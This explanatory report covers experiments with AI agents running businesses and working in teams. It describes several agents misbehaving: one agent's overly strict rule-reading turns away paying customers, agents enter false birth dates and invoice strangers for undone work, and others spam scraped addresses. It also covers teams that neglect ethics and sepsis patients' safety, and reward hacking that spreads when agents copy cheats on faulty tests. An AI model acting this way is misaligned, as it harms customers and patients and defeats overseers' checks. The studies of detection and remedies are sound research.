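GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest loss because it was the least active. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, asked for human help 21 times, and interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. A business that spent nothing would have beaten all 15. Ranking by profit over such a short period counts the full cost of advertising but not what the business learns from it or the customers who might return.

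The ranking is also uncertain. With five businesses per model, the $113 gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 is about 1.3 standard errors, so chance could easily have produced it. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon is about three standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance.

Claude Fable 5.2 sold mainly energy-code reports for builders and funeral programs, and spent about $2.45 for every dollar of revenue. It turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, with the same costs and average price, its revenue would have been about $1,640, still slightly below its costs of $1,711. A person who ran a new business only from Monday to Thursday would probably also lose money. Andon Labs did not test a person for comparison, and its figures leave out the cost of running the models.

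The test is therefore weak evidence about whether these businesses could eventually have made money, but it shows that an agent can invent a product, build a website, find customers and deliver within a few days. It also gives some evidence about honesty, which takes less time to observe than profit. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered a false birth date on a sign-up form and promised customers things it did not yet have, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused to give a false date.

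An earlier test with looser instructions produced worse conduct. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300 and a computer, and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue. Email providers had blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, so it instead invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and spammed them. Most of the agents were asleep for the majority of the test, one of them for over 40 hours without a break.

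The invoices were an attempt to get money without providing anything in return. Bottleneck Labs voided them, so the harm was small, but an ordinary company might have noticed only when the recipients complained. The agents' computing cost about $2,800, or $400 each, more than their starting money. Because the tests used different models as well as different rules, it is unclear whether Andon Labs' ban on unsolicited messages would have restrained Qwen 3.8.

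### Teams that served the client better and behaved worse

Each of Andon Labs' shops uses several agents. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent acts as chief executive while others handle purchasing, customers and deliveries. Dividing the work this way can let a company do more at once, but it may leave no agent considering the whole decision.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic and two partner organizations, tested the effect of this division in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They compared a single agent with a team of agents running on the same model. Ten of the 12 tasks were to write a consulting proposal, and were based on cases in which American regulators had penalized companies, such as a bank that raised its profits through discriminatory lending. In the team, agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst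 and web-search intern emailed one another, and one of them wrote the proposal. The other two tasks were to build software that recommends news articles and software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

An AI grader scored each proposal for business value and for ethics, using the published principles that Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored 0.55 higher than single agents on business value and 0.48 lower on ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. Single agents refused unethical requests more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the ethics gap. Human raters, who judged 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams, also found the teams' proposals less ethical, scoring them 0.38, compared with 0.72 for single agents' proposals. The raters were crowdworkers, not ethicists,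 and their scores agreed only moderately with the grader's.

The transcripts suggest two causes. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider ethics, while single agents, which handled the whole problem, always did. And when a team member raised an ethical concern, the others often ignored the email and stopped writing to that agent. In the software tasks, agents reviewed one another's work but tended to run the existing tests and approve it. Similarly, in Ackoff's department store, each department did its own job well but the store as a whole suffered.

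The gap varied by model. With Claude Opus 4.5 it almost disappeared in the consulting and sepsis tasks but stayed the same in the news task. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 there was little difference because its single agents also scored low on ethics. With GPT-5 Mini, single agents did better even on business value, because agents in teams often failed to send emails in the right format. Shen and colleagues designed every task so that business and ethics conflicted, so the results do not show how teams behave when the two goals agree.

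### Who is responsible for the whole

Later models did not sustain the improvement seen with Claude Opus 4.5, so better models may not solve the problem. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) repeated the software tasks with five Claude models, using a team of one project manager and eight programmers.

In the sepsis task, each team wrote a program to decide which patients to treat, at $4,000 each, and which to discharge, at $500. The instructions asked the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 patients and would miss at least half the cases. The agents could not meet both requirements,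 so they had to choose between protecting patients and keeping to the budget.

The single agents favored saving patients much more than the teams did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents, or about 16 more missed cases out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. In the news task, though, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company could not have predicted how a team would behave from tests of a single agent, or from a test of the same team on another task.

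Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Psychologists first studied it in bystanders to emergencies. A programmer agent assigned one module may never run the finished program on patient data, so it never sees the missed cases. If it does see them, it may decide that they fall outside its assignment. Developers usually want agents to stay within their assignments, which makes the problem hard to train away.

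Having agents review one another's work, with or without instructions to look for safety problems, did not reliably close the gap, and neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety. A group chat helped some models but not others. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write down the safety goals and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. The table shows how much each arrangement raised the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team. The last column shows how much of that gain remained after accounting for whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

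| Arrangement | Gain, in percentage points | Gain left after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24 | 4 |
| Team with group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead seems to have worked by making sure that somebody checked the whole program, and the document by making each programmer more cautious. The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence that the remedies worked. An AI model read the transcripts to decide whether agents had noticed and fixed problems. It had to support its judgments with quotations, but it knew how many cases each program had missed, which could have influenced them. In the news task, the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. All the models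 were Anthropic's.

In Project Vend, by contrast, separating roles clearly had helped. An agent can sell T-shirts well without knowing about snacks, but the safety of a sepsis program depends on how all its modules work together. Companies might therefore do better to divide work among agents when they can also judge the results separately, though neither study tested this. Extra agents also cost more. In Kanke's experiment, a set of five proposals cost about $24 from a research team and $15 from a single agent, and the teams' proposals were not measurably better on average.

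### Cheating that spreads between agents

Diffusion of responsibility leaves problems unsolved, and agents can also pick up misconduct from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. The agents wrote computer programs, and one test for each program was wrong. If the correct answer was 8, the test might accept only 7. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and report the fault. It cheated if it wrote code that returned 7 for that input, which its instructions forbade. For a cheating agent, passing tests had replaced writing working software as the goal, as Goodhart's law would predict.

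Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which marked each submission as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record used one themselves. Vaid offers two explanations. One is that an accepted cheat shows agents that the group tolerates cheating, and they often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. The other is that any visible cheat, even a rejected one, shows agents how to pass a test that no honest program can pass. Both explanations may be correct, because agents copied the same cheat more often when the record marked it as accepted.

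Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second programming problem, no agent broke the rule in 3,055 submissions, so the spread depended heavily on the task. It also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold for other Claude models, because Hu and colleagues (2026), cited by Vaid, found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

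Warnings worked much better before the cheat was marked as accepted. When an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if nobody had yet marked the cheat as accepted, and 82% cheated if the record listed it as accepted. In another experiment without acceptance labels, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning cut that to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2.

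The task was artificial, because every problem had a test that agents could pass only by cheating, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first example of cheating. Agents at work might rarely face a test that honest work cannot pass. Still, some agents cheated without an example to copy. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when told in a single sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 that did not see the sentence.

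Vaid recommends that companies accept an agent's work only after it passes tests the agent cannot see, and that they let honest agents report cheating before the work is accepted. Once a cheat had been accepted, adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Vaid did not test whether deleting the cheat from the record would work better.
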